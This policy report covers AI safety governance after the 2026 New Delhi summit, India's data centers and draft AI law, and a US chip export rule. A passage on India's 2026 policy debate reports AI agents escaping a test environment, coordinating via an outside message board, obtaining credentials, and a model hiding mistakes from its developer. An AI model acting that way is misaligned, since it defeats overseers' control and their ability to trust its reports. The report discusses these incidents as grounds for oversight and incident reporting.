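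In a session on February 20, Singh said that Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report identifies the risks of frontier models, but that governments also need technical tools and benchmarks to detect them. An organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities could help India with this. But Singh's examples were about how well models perform in India's 22 official languages.

### What risk organizations did in New Delhi

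Some of this work started in the months before the summit, when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a university research group, held a closed-door dialogue on science and safety in New Delhi. Its partners were two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation. India's IT ministry made the dialogue an official pre-summit event, and the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, attended.

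AI Safety Connect was the most visible safety group at the summit and held three events of its own. Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes founded it to involve more of the world in frontier safety, and it meets twice a year, at the AI summits and at the UN General Assembly. Miailhe told Transformer he was worried that seven working groups would dilute what had begun at Bletchley.

The first was a full day of panels and workshops for about 250 people from governments, companies, universities and non-profits, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told them that middle powers were "not powerless spectators" because the AI supply chain depends on many countries. Amitabh Kant, formerly India's chief G20 negotiator, shared the summit's main concern, access, and argued that AI would not be fit for purpose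 unless women, farmers and students could use it.

The second event was an evening meeting with companies on February 19, a few hours after the Indian government announced the summit's voluntary company commitments. Hodes welcomed the commitments but asked for more, according to Asianet Newsable's *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event*.

The third event, a February 20 panel on international safety coordination, was part of the main summit and the most relevant to compute hosts. The panel, described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states cannot set the rules for AI systems built elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy and invest in testing. She compared this to aviation, where regulators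 decide how far apart aircraft must be on a runway only after long research and simulation. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. He wanted permanent institutions and funding for the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Southeast Asian governments established in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship.

Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common system for reporting AI incidents that could grow into an international response center. Such a center would be useful to countries that host data centers. If a model escaped its operator's control in a data center in Johor, Malaysian officials would need to know whom to warn and who could help.

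Jaan Tallinn, who funds risk research, made the much harder request that the leading labs slow their race toward superintelligence and be more open about their work. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has authority over those labs, though both could support the request diplomatically. Teo and Gobind spoke about testing and enforcement, which their governments can pay for themselves, so risk organizations have more to offer them in those areas.

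The panel's listed speakers included no Indian officials. According to Digital Watch's schedule, Singh was speaking at the same hour at the launch of a new research network elsewhere at the summit.

Brookings reports that The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, also took part in discussions about safety and evaluation. Many of these were about how the newest models already score near the maximum on existing tests, so the tests no longer show how capable the models are. Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi.

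A network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia held a closed-door dialogue at the summit on AI infrastructure, regulation and safety, and later published a summary. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organization, runs the network's secretariat.

These events gave risk organizations access to ministers and officials they rarely meet. But lasting engagement with India requires an Indian partner that stays in contact with the government between summits. The research network launched on February 20 is the best candidate.

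### The Global South research network

Before the summit, Transformer reported on plans for a "Global South Research Network on AI Safety." It launched as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Hodes had complained that same week that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these events.

The network has 15 member organizations. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and the responsible AI center at IIT Madras, both Indian, along with the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The members include Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute but no Gulf institution. Singh promised that the IndiaAI Mission would support the network.

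At the launch, which Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab presented five projects for the coming year:

- Benchmarks for how well models work in many languages.
- A classification of the harms AI causes to women, as the basis for a database of incidents.
- Guidance for governments on buying AI systems.
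- Better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on labor markets.
- Tests of whether AI health tools meet the needs of doctors.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a problem such work could catch. A pregnant woman in Malawi might tell a health chatbot that her waters have broken, a sign that she should go to a clinic. The phrase in the local language literally means that she has thrown away water, so a model that relies on English could miss the emergency.

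None of the five projects is about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but the language work could be useful for all three. Safeguards may be weaker outside English, and few safety teams have enough native speakers to check. The network could fill a gap in frontier testing by adding dangerous requests to its language benchmarks. It would need to work with specialists who know which requests are dangerous, and handle the answers carefully.

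Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said this is difficult because researchers in the global south lack compute, inside access to the models, and people trained to attack models in search of weaknesses. He called the network "timely but also late." By his count, Kenya was the only global south member of the international network of AI safety institutes. He also wanted the definition of safety to include misinformation, bias and environmental damage. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at about the same time and asked them to coordinate instead of competing.

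### The declaration

When the summit closed, 86 countries and two international organizations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91.

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration contains no binding steps and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects such as the trusted AI commons. On security, they agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important." *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by IAPS, an American think tank that works on AI risk, points out that the declaration, unlike those from Bletchley and Seoul, never mentions frontier AI or its risks.

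The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier but endorsed the New Delhi statement. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the statement because it didn't set up any global governance. China, Russia, Iran and Israel endorsed it too, which is impressive diplomacy but also suggests that the statement required little of them.

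Several compute hosts are on the list, including India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. Qatar, Malaysia and Thailand are missing, although a Malaysian minister spoke at the summit. Because the declaration imposes no duties, their absence is weak evidence of their views on risk.

Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), criticizes the lack of enforceable safety standards. He also finds it striking that the declaration leaves out the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet five months later. He concedes that the earlier summits did not produce binding standards either. Their successes were practical, such as new AI safety institutes and the promises companies made in Seoul.

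### The two company commitments

The Indian government also obtained the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments from AI companies. Both are voluntary. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives their titles and purposes.

The first is "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage." Companies agree to analyze how people use their systems and to publish the results in anonymized, aggregated form, to help governments understand the effects of AI on jobs, skills and productivity. In the second, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations," companies agree to work with governments and others on data sets and tests for languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect. Companies can choose their own tools and methods.

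The Asia Group's *India’s AI trajectory from consensus to capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as signatories to the New Delhi pact, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere. If the longer list is complete, seven of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul also signed in New Delhi. The nine missing from the list include xAI, Mistral, China's Zhipu AI, and both Emirati signatories from Seoul, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

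IAPS calls the new commitments a retreat from those made in Seoul. They would never require a company to hold back a model. But IAPS also notes that the Seoul commitments have had limited practical effect. A modest commitment that companies keep could do more good than an ambitious one they ignore, though it would do little about catastrophic risk.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that other reactions were also mixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but the official outcome included none of it.

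The commitments are also evidence of India's leverage. Before the summit, Singh told Transformer that he wanted companies to share usage data and that getting them to agree was "a work in progress." Within days they had signed a version of it. These companies want Indian users, and some announced large investments in the country the same week. The request was easy to grant, and Anthropic already published such data. But India could have asked for something equally easy that is relevant to catastrophic risk, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests in Hindi, or a contact to notify the Indian government about serious incidents. There is no public sign that it did, or that a risk organization had proposed it.

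### A small forum or a broad one

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a summit like this is the right place to discuss it. The case for a smaller forum comes from Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo published before the Paris summit. It proposes splitting the series into two tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of the most advanced AI | Public benefits of advanced AI and its effects on society |
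| Countries | A core group of leading AI countries | A broader group, invited by the host or proposed by a committee of Track 1 members |
| Agenda | Set by the Track 1 countries | Set by the host |
| Choice of summit host | Members can bid and vote | No vote |
| Political declarations | The main focus | Other kinds of results |

The leading AI companies would join Track 1, at least as observers. A country could qualify for Track 1 through its AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, or its AI regulation.

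Lucia Velasco of Oxford explained the reasoning to Transformer shortly before the New Delhi summit. She asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind it. If the latest model showed signs of rogue behavior in a particular facility, she said, discussing it with every country would make no sense.

Her argument is convincing for most countries, but not for those that host AI data centers. If OpenAI lost control of a model in Abu Dhabi, the United States would have to talk to the Emirati government. Hosting compute is not among the memo's suggested criteria for Track 1. India might qualify through its experts and the UAE through its own developers, but Malaysia and Qatar would probably end up in Track 2, with no say over the safety agenda. The organizers could add hosting a large share of the world's compute to the criteria.

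The omission may reflect who wrote the memo. Its 30 authors work at institutions in Europe, North America and China, and none lists an affiliation in the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America. They expected critics to say that a separate track for advanced AI would divide the field artificially, and replied that the risks of advanced AI are unusual enough to justify one.

Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that the AI safety field had done a poor job of bringing the global south into the conversation, and called this a flaw. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, said mainstream safety discussions had not adequately included the expertise and realities of the global south. Thigo argued at the network's launch that a handful of institutions should not decide which risks count.

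Iliadis and Adams are right that the field neglected these countries, but inviting them does not guarantee a discussion of catastrophic risk. Many of their governments are more worried about getting access to AI, and the New Delhi agenda was about access. A broad forum led by a country with those priorities will tend to produce language benchmarks and training programs. These are worthwhile, but the UN and others already work on them, as Transformer points out.

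Safety commitments became weaker as the summits grew, but a smaller forum in 2026 might not have achieved much more. Quintin Chou-Lambert, a UN official, put the number of countries at around 30 in Seoul, more than 60 in Paris and over 100 in New Delhi. Over the same period, the French and Indian hosts chose different priorities, and the United States turned against international rules. Even a small forum would still have needed Kratsios's agreement.

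A small forum can still include the countries whose data centers run dangerous models. Fewer than 30 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, among them India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE. A core group of that size could discuss those models seriously. The two sides are also closer than they look. Miailhe, who helped write the memo, runs an organization that aims to involve more countries in frontier safety.

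An international governance expert gave Transformer a more modest defense of the big summits, arguing that the important thing was for the series to continue so that governments would already have a place to meet if something went badly wrong around 2029.

### What followed by late 2026

In May 2026 the new network announced its first large project, a Global South AI Safety Report, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The report will examine how people in the Global South build and use AI, what harms follow, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The network plans to publish it before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027. In a submission to the UN dialogue, the network also asked for independent testing capacity and more attention to concentrated power. It has some contact with researchers who study frontier risks, since Aneja attended a scientific exchange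 on AI safety in Singapore, but its announced plans concentrate on harms from everyday use.

The company commitments have produced fewer visible results. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that participants at international AI meetings in the summer of 2026 generally agreed that they still needed more data on how people use AI. Companies had promised in February to publish such data. Some may have done so since, but without a deadline or an agreed format, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept its promise or is publishing what it would have published anyway.

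The proposal for two tracks is also still current. In July, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) updated the memo to account for the larger summits and the new UN dialogue. Bengio was again a co-author.

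## India's data centers and its policy on frontier AI risk

At the New Delhi summit, India asked AI companies for usage data and language tests, which required little of them. It is now preparing an AI law that could require more. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all plan to expand their computing in India, and the IT minister said in October 2026 that the risks of AI had become serious enough to need legislation. But the government has not yet published a consultation paper on the law, and its AI Safety Institute is still not formally constituted.

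### Who is building India's data centers

India had 1.7 gigawatts of working data center capacity in August 2026, four times as much as six years earlier, according to Energetica India's *India’s Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026). Another 1.3 gigawatts is under construction, and developers have the land, power and permits for 3.2 more. The working total includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it is not directly comparable to the 1 gigawatt of AI compute planned for Stargate UAE.

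Companies have announced far more than this. Adani and Reliance, two Indian conglomerates, have committed $210 billion. That is 45% of all announced investment, which implies a total of about $467 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate the total would pay for about 12 gigawatts. Only 4.5 gigawatts are under construction or ready to start, so most of the money has no approved site yet.

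The largest American AI companies have all made commitments, several of them with an Indian partner:

| User | Announced commitment | Indian partner |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 168 megawatts in Jamnagar, Gujarat, due by mid-2028 | Reliance |
| OpenAI | 100 megawatts, possibly 1 gigawatt later | Tata |
| Google | About $15 billion for 2026–30, including a campus in Visakhapatnam | Adani |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years from 2026 | None named |
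| Amazon | $8.3 billion for its Mumbai cloud region | None named |

The figures for Microsoft and Amazon come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Data Center Boom Shifts Into a Capital-Intensive Phase*. Together with Google's, they add up to about half of the $84 billion that Energetica India attributes to the three companies. Reliance is reportedly building 3 gigawatts of data center capacity in Jamnagar (Outlook Business, *India's Data Centre Boom*).

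Indian companies will own many of the buildings, but probably not the chips inside. Reliance will handle design, construction, utilities, power, network connections and managed services for the data center it is developing with Meta, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026). Reliance's listed responsibilities do not include chips, so Meta will probably supply them. The two companies were already close, as Meta has owned 9.98% of Reliance's Jio Platforms since 2020.

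These sites could add substantially to the compute of the companies using them. If Tata's first 100 megawatts hold chips like those planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE, they will provide about 126,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 7% of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. By the same method, the Jamnagar site would provide about a fifth as much compute as Meta's lab was using then. Both companies' compute is growing quickly, so the shares will be smaller when the sites open.

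### The government's chip pool

The Indian government also offers cheap computing to local startups and universities through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI program. The program has more than 38,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for AI, and rents them for ₹65 an hour (less than one US dollar), according to PIB, the government's press office. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the summit that 20,000 more would arrive within weeks, according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*. Five weeks later, his ministry still gave the total as 38,000.

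This is a small amount of compute. Even if all 58,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would equal about a third of 1% of the world total and less than a quarter of the first stage of Stargate UAE. The program also divides them among many users. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports 190 approved projects, which would get 200 chips each if they shared the 38,000 equally.

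Some of the projects develop Indian models. The program chose 12 startups from more than 500 proposals in its first two phases, and in November 2026 it launched the Chariot-1 models, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). None of these developers is close to the frontier in compute, but the government has more direct control over them than over Meta or OpenAI because it decides who gets the subsidized chips. It could require dangerous-capability tests from any startup that wants a large allocation, without passing a new law.

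### What India can refuse or demand

The government's authority over the Jamnagar site is unusually strong because Reliance is an Indian company operating in India. Officials could order Reliance, which has no foreign parent company to consult, to hand over records, cut the power or disconnect the network. Officials would still need Meta's help to learn what Meta's chips were computing.

India has given up some of its bargaining power to attract these projects. The national government has granted data centers infrastructure status, and some state governments have eased land-use rules, DW reports. India also offers foreign cloud providers a tax holiday until 2047, part of a framework that ANI's *India's Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1500 MW, Fueling Digital Growth* describes as a way to provide investment certainty. A sudden safety requirement could undermine that certainty. Gujarat,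 Andhra Pradesh, Maharashtra and other states are also likely to compete for the same projects, so a condition set by one state might send a developer to another, which a national rule would avoid.

The electricity grid may be a better source of leverage. Energetica India reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects data centers' electricity demand in India to grow from 11 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 91 in 2035. Slow construction of transmission lines has already delayed some power plants. Because months of delay are costly for developers, India could offer faster grid connections to companies that accept audits or know-your-customer checks, though it would first have to build the lines.

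India's users give it leverage even over companies with no data center there. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026. India banned TikTok in 2020, so it could credibly threaten to block another foreign app. But blocking ChatGPT would hurt the Indian students, teachers and developers who use it, so the government would probably do it only in a serious dispute. It could more easily require evidence of safety before a bank or government department uses a new model. OpenAI and its competitors want those customers, and India would lose little if one company refused to provide the evidence.

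The government can't easily withhold engineering talent, because Indian engineers choose their own employers. Many work for foreign companies, some of them in those companies' Indian offices, known as global capability centers. The government could benefit more from hiring engineers, since testing frontier models itself would require people who can write software, attack a model's safeguards and interpret the results. India has many who could learn to do this, though AI companies can pay them more than a public institute can.

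### Pax Silica

In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. India depends on imports for the most important part of that chain, GPUs. In a statement quoted by TelecomTalk, the IT ministry said GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country."

Membership in the alliance gives India some protection against losing access to American chips. The United States placed India in Country Group A:5 in 2018, eight years before the UAE, so India did not need the alliance to get that status. Even so, the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped India's chip imports, and Tata's first 100 megawatts of data center capacity for OpenAI could hold chips amounting to two and a half times the basic cap. Membership would strengthen India's case against a similar future cap, though it does not bind the Commerce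 Department.

Belonging to an American alliance has mostly political drawbacks for India. India presents itself as a leader of the Global South, and membership makes it less convincing as a spokesman for countries that want to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China. India may also come under pressure to limit its technology ties with China. It would then depend even more on American suppliers, and might be more reluctant to make demands of OpenAI or Google.

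Pax Silica could still help reduce catastrophic risk, because it brings the United States together with several countries that host AI data centers, including India, the UAE and Qatar. These countries could agree on how to protect model weights in each other's data centers and whom to warn after a theft. Both subjects are close to supply chain security, so officials could add them to the alliance's agenda without turning it into a forum on AI safety.

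### The policy debate in 2026

India had no plan for a general AI law at the start of the year. The IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, released in November 2025, rely on existing laws and sector regulators. The government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says the guidelines prioritize "innovation over restraint."

The ministry was reconsidering by the summer. In July, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported that the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, thought existing laws had coped with the first problems AI caused but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks changed. The concerns then included cyberattacks and deepfakes (realistic but fabricated videos, images or recordings).

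Then several AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their developers' control. In the most widely discussed case, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behavior, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Researchers at leading companies publicly warned of catastrophe, and calls for a pause grew.

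On September 21, IT ministry sources said India had no reason to slow its work on AI, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The calls for a pause were about frontier models, they said, and "we are not at the frontier end of it." They said India mainly wanted applications and models that worked for its own people.

This is a reasonable answer to whether Indian startups should stop their research, but it is less convincing as a policy for a country that will host frontier companies. *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (Dey, 2026) reports that the site is meant to support Meta's global AI and computing infrastructure. Meta could therefore train or run a frontier model in Gujarat even if no Indian company ever builds one.

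More usefully, the same sources said that Indian rules on reporting cyber incidents already cover an AI agent that takes unauthorized actions, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and the required content of reports. India could use these rules as an early warning system without waiting for an AI law. But they would miss some dangerous behavior. Stealing credentials is plainly a cyber incident, but hiding mistakes from a developer, as a model did in another of OpenAI's cases, may not be. The ministry could close this gap by asking companies to report serious attempts by a model to deceive its operators or avoid monitoring, whether or not it broke into anything.

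In late September, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety and incidents. On October 7, Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, responded that the two countries should not write safety rules alone and that India and others must be part of the talks. He cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos as evidence that AI urgently needs rules, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Within about two weeks, one part of the ministry had treated frontier models mainly as other countries' problem and another had claimed a role in governing them. These positions are compatible if India wants other countries to restrain their developers while its own continue as before, but American and Chinese negotiators will probably ask what India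 would contribute.

The next day, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted it to focus on "safety related to AI use," with deepfakes as his main example, and that he also mentioned training workers and leaving nobody behind. He said industry would have to take primary responsibility for managing the risks. On October 23 he went further and said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

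Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on December 6 that the ministry blamed advances in AI models for the delay. The consultation paper was then about four weeks overdue. The delay is worthwhile if officials are rewriting a paper about deepfakes to cover more dangerous models. But the ministry could also use this explanation to justify waiting indefinitely, because models will keep advancing.

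The delay leaves time to influence the first draft. An AI risk organization could propose a few specific duties for data center operators, such as know-your-customer checks and advance notice of the largest training runs. Writing a submission takes few resources, and a consultation is one of the few occasions when an Indian ministry invites outsiders to comment. An Indian partner would make the proposal more credible, particularly if the ministry suspected foreigners of trying to hold back Indian developers.

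### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute that is organized differently from those in Britain and the United States. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which the IndiaAI Mission is the hub and universities, research centers and companies carry out the projects. Each partner sets up a small institute cell. The government invited applications from prospective partners in May 2025 and extended the deadline to July.

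The institute's mandate, published by IndiaAI, is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks for reducing AI risks, write guidelines suited to India, train people, and strengthen the country's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems." Only the last task clearly relates to catastrophic risk, and the mandate gives no details of what it involves. The institute also has no power under the mandate to demand access to a model, delay a release, or investigate an accident.

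The institute's status is unclear, but it seems to be a research program that has not yet become a separate body with its own staff. IndiaAI wrote in 2025 that the government had established it, but the Governance Guidelines, released that November, recommended establishing an AI safety institute. In October 2026, when there were 13 safety projects, Shrivastava said the number would increase after the institute's "formal constitution."

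This explains why commentators still want India to create one. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an October opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warns that if India waits, other countries will decide what safety means for the developing world. The same month, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark," although benchmarks were one of the institute's first tasks.

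The hub-and-spoke design is cheap and can start quickly, and a university in Chennai may know more about Tamil than any central office in New Delhi would. But the design suits research on bias or language better than tests of unreleased frontier models. OpenAI would want a single partner with secure computers and vetted staff before sharing such a model or the details of a dangerous capability. Officials would also need a team they could call that night if an AI agent escaped from a data center in Jamnagar. A network of part-time university cells can't easily provide such a partner or team.

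A small central team could test AI models for dangerous behavior. It might begin with a few dozen people, a reserved part of the government's chip pool and voluntary testing agreements with the companies that operate in India. The pool is large enough to run many tests, though too small to train a frontier model. The team could focus on how models respond to dangerous requests in Indian languages, which foreign institutes are poorly placed to test.

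Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wants more than an institute. He told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release. He specializes in AI testing, so his business might benefit if tests were mandatory, but he is right that voluntary testing depends on the companies' goodwill. An institute could still come first, because a regulator without staff who understand frontier models would have to rely on what the companies told it.

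### Who works on catastrophic risk in India

Several Indian organizations work on AI governance, but catastrophic risk does not appear to be the main subject of any of the best-known ones.

Carnegie India, a foreign policy think tank, was early to discuss an Indian AI safety institute. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024), published in June, compared different countries' approaches and examined whether India needed an institute. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri 2024) then drew on discussions with industry and government to sketch what one might look like. The government announced its institute a few months later. The essays may have contributed to that decision, though India was also under pressure to keep up with Britain, the United States and Japan, which already had institutes.

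The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras has closer working ties with officials. In December 2025, it and the IndiaAI Mission hosted a conference in Chennai on safe and trusted AI that included a closed-door meeting of a summit working group, according to Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*. Digital Futures Lab, an Indian organization which co-founded the research network launched at the summit with the Centre, focuses on AI's social effects.

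The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi works with the Global Network Initiative, an international group concerned with human rights online, to widen participation in AI governance. The initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* (2026), written for that project, covers AI safety institutes and the harms of general-purpose AI. Legal researchers like these could help draft an incident-reporting rule, even if they have never tested a model.

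There are no public figures on how many people in India work full time on catastrophic risk or how much funding their organizations receive. There are also none on the kinds of fellowships and community groups through which many young researchers elsewhere enter the field. A funder that wanted to support this work could start with people the ministry already trusts. One or two frontier safety specialists at IIT Madras would probably influence Indian policy more than a new organization with the same budget, because officials already attend the center's meetings. A new organization would, however, be freer to criticize the government.

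### Everyday harms and frontier risks

Many Indians who follow AI policy think jobs, deepfakes and access deserve priority. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts say that wider adoption of AI and managing its consequences are more immediate concerns for India than a slowdown at the frontier. Deepfakes already deceive people. A worker who loses a job to AI or a farmer who can't use it in their own language has a problem today that the Indian government can do something about. The government has much less control over how a company in San Francisco trains its next model.

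Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, made a version of this argument to Business Standard. He called India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and warned that a general AI law would burden startups that build on foreign models. He would keep rules for models voluntary and set binding rules for companies' use of AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. But he thinks India urgently needs to be able to test AI systems independently.

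The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for leaving frontier risks to others. A company in Bengaluru that uses a foreign agent to write software gives it passwords and access to internal systems. If the agent behaves as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face case, the damage may occur in India while the engineers who understand the model are in California. An agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory can also attack Indian computers even if no Indian company uses it. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) calls frontier AI a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and argues that India needs stronger evaluation and oversight of its own.

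These incidents did not cause a catastrophe, and ordinary cybersecurity might have prevented some of them. They do not prove that India should spend more on frontier risk than on deepfakes, but most of what India could do next would address both. An institute that can test agents would help protect banks from fraud and from a model that evades control, and the reporting rules that the ministry is tightening would cover both.

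The disagreement is sharper over when binding rules for frontier models should begin. Mangalwedhe would reconsider voluntary rules if an Indian lab trained a model at frontier scale, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India. Waiting for systemic harm makes sense for unfair lending, which a regulator can detect and correct, but not for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Neither condition would be met if a foreign company trained a frontier model in an Indian data center, as Meta may be able to do in Jamnagar by 2028.

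## Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil under the November 2026 chip rule

On November 16, 2026, the US government announced that exporters would need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also limits how much computing power a data center in any country can rent to Chinese companies. India is not one of the five countries, but the rental limit applies to its data centers. Malaysia has the most to lose, and its data center industry was in trouble before the rule came out.

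### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as its reason for naming the five countries. Diversion means passing chips on to a buyer, usually in China, that could not have imported them legally. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company needs a license to do the same.

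The rental limit is the bigger change in the law. Since 2009 the bureau had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could legally rent one. The bureau has now restricted the supply of chips to the data centers that rent them out.

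The rule covers data centers "wherever located" if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. News summaries disagree about this scope. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) matches the rule's text, describing data centers anywhere that serve companies from those nations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes data centers "in arms-embargoed nations." The bureau will consider license applications for these rentals case by case rather than ban them, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

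The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. Still, 760 H100s could train DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open models of late 2024, in about five months, based on DeepSeek's report that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on hardware with the same score as an H100.

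The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer might therefore rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. This would work for running a finished model but not for training a large one, which needs fast connections between all the chips.

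| Situation | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company imports chips for Malaysian customers | Yes |
| Microsoft imports chips for its own data center in Malaysia | No, but the exporter must report |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys chips | Yes, as before |
| A data center in any country rents more than the limit to a Chinese company | Yes |
| The same data center rents less than the limit | Not for the rental |
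| An Indian company imports chips for Indian customers | Generally no |

The requirement for Chinese subsidiaries dates from 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the bureau reminded exporters of it in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

### Customer checks and the 90-day deadline

Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns any part of them. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot defend itself by declining to ask. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may also need a license.

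An operator that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems has to know what the customer is computing as well as who the customer is. It must be able to tell a program that picks TikTok videos from a language model in training, an ability that oversight of catastrophic risk also requires.

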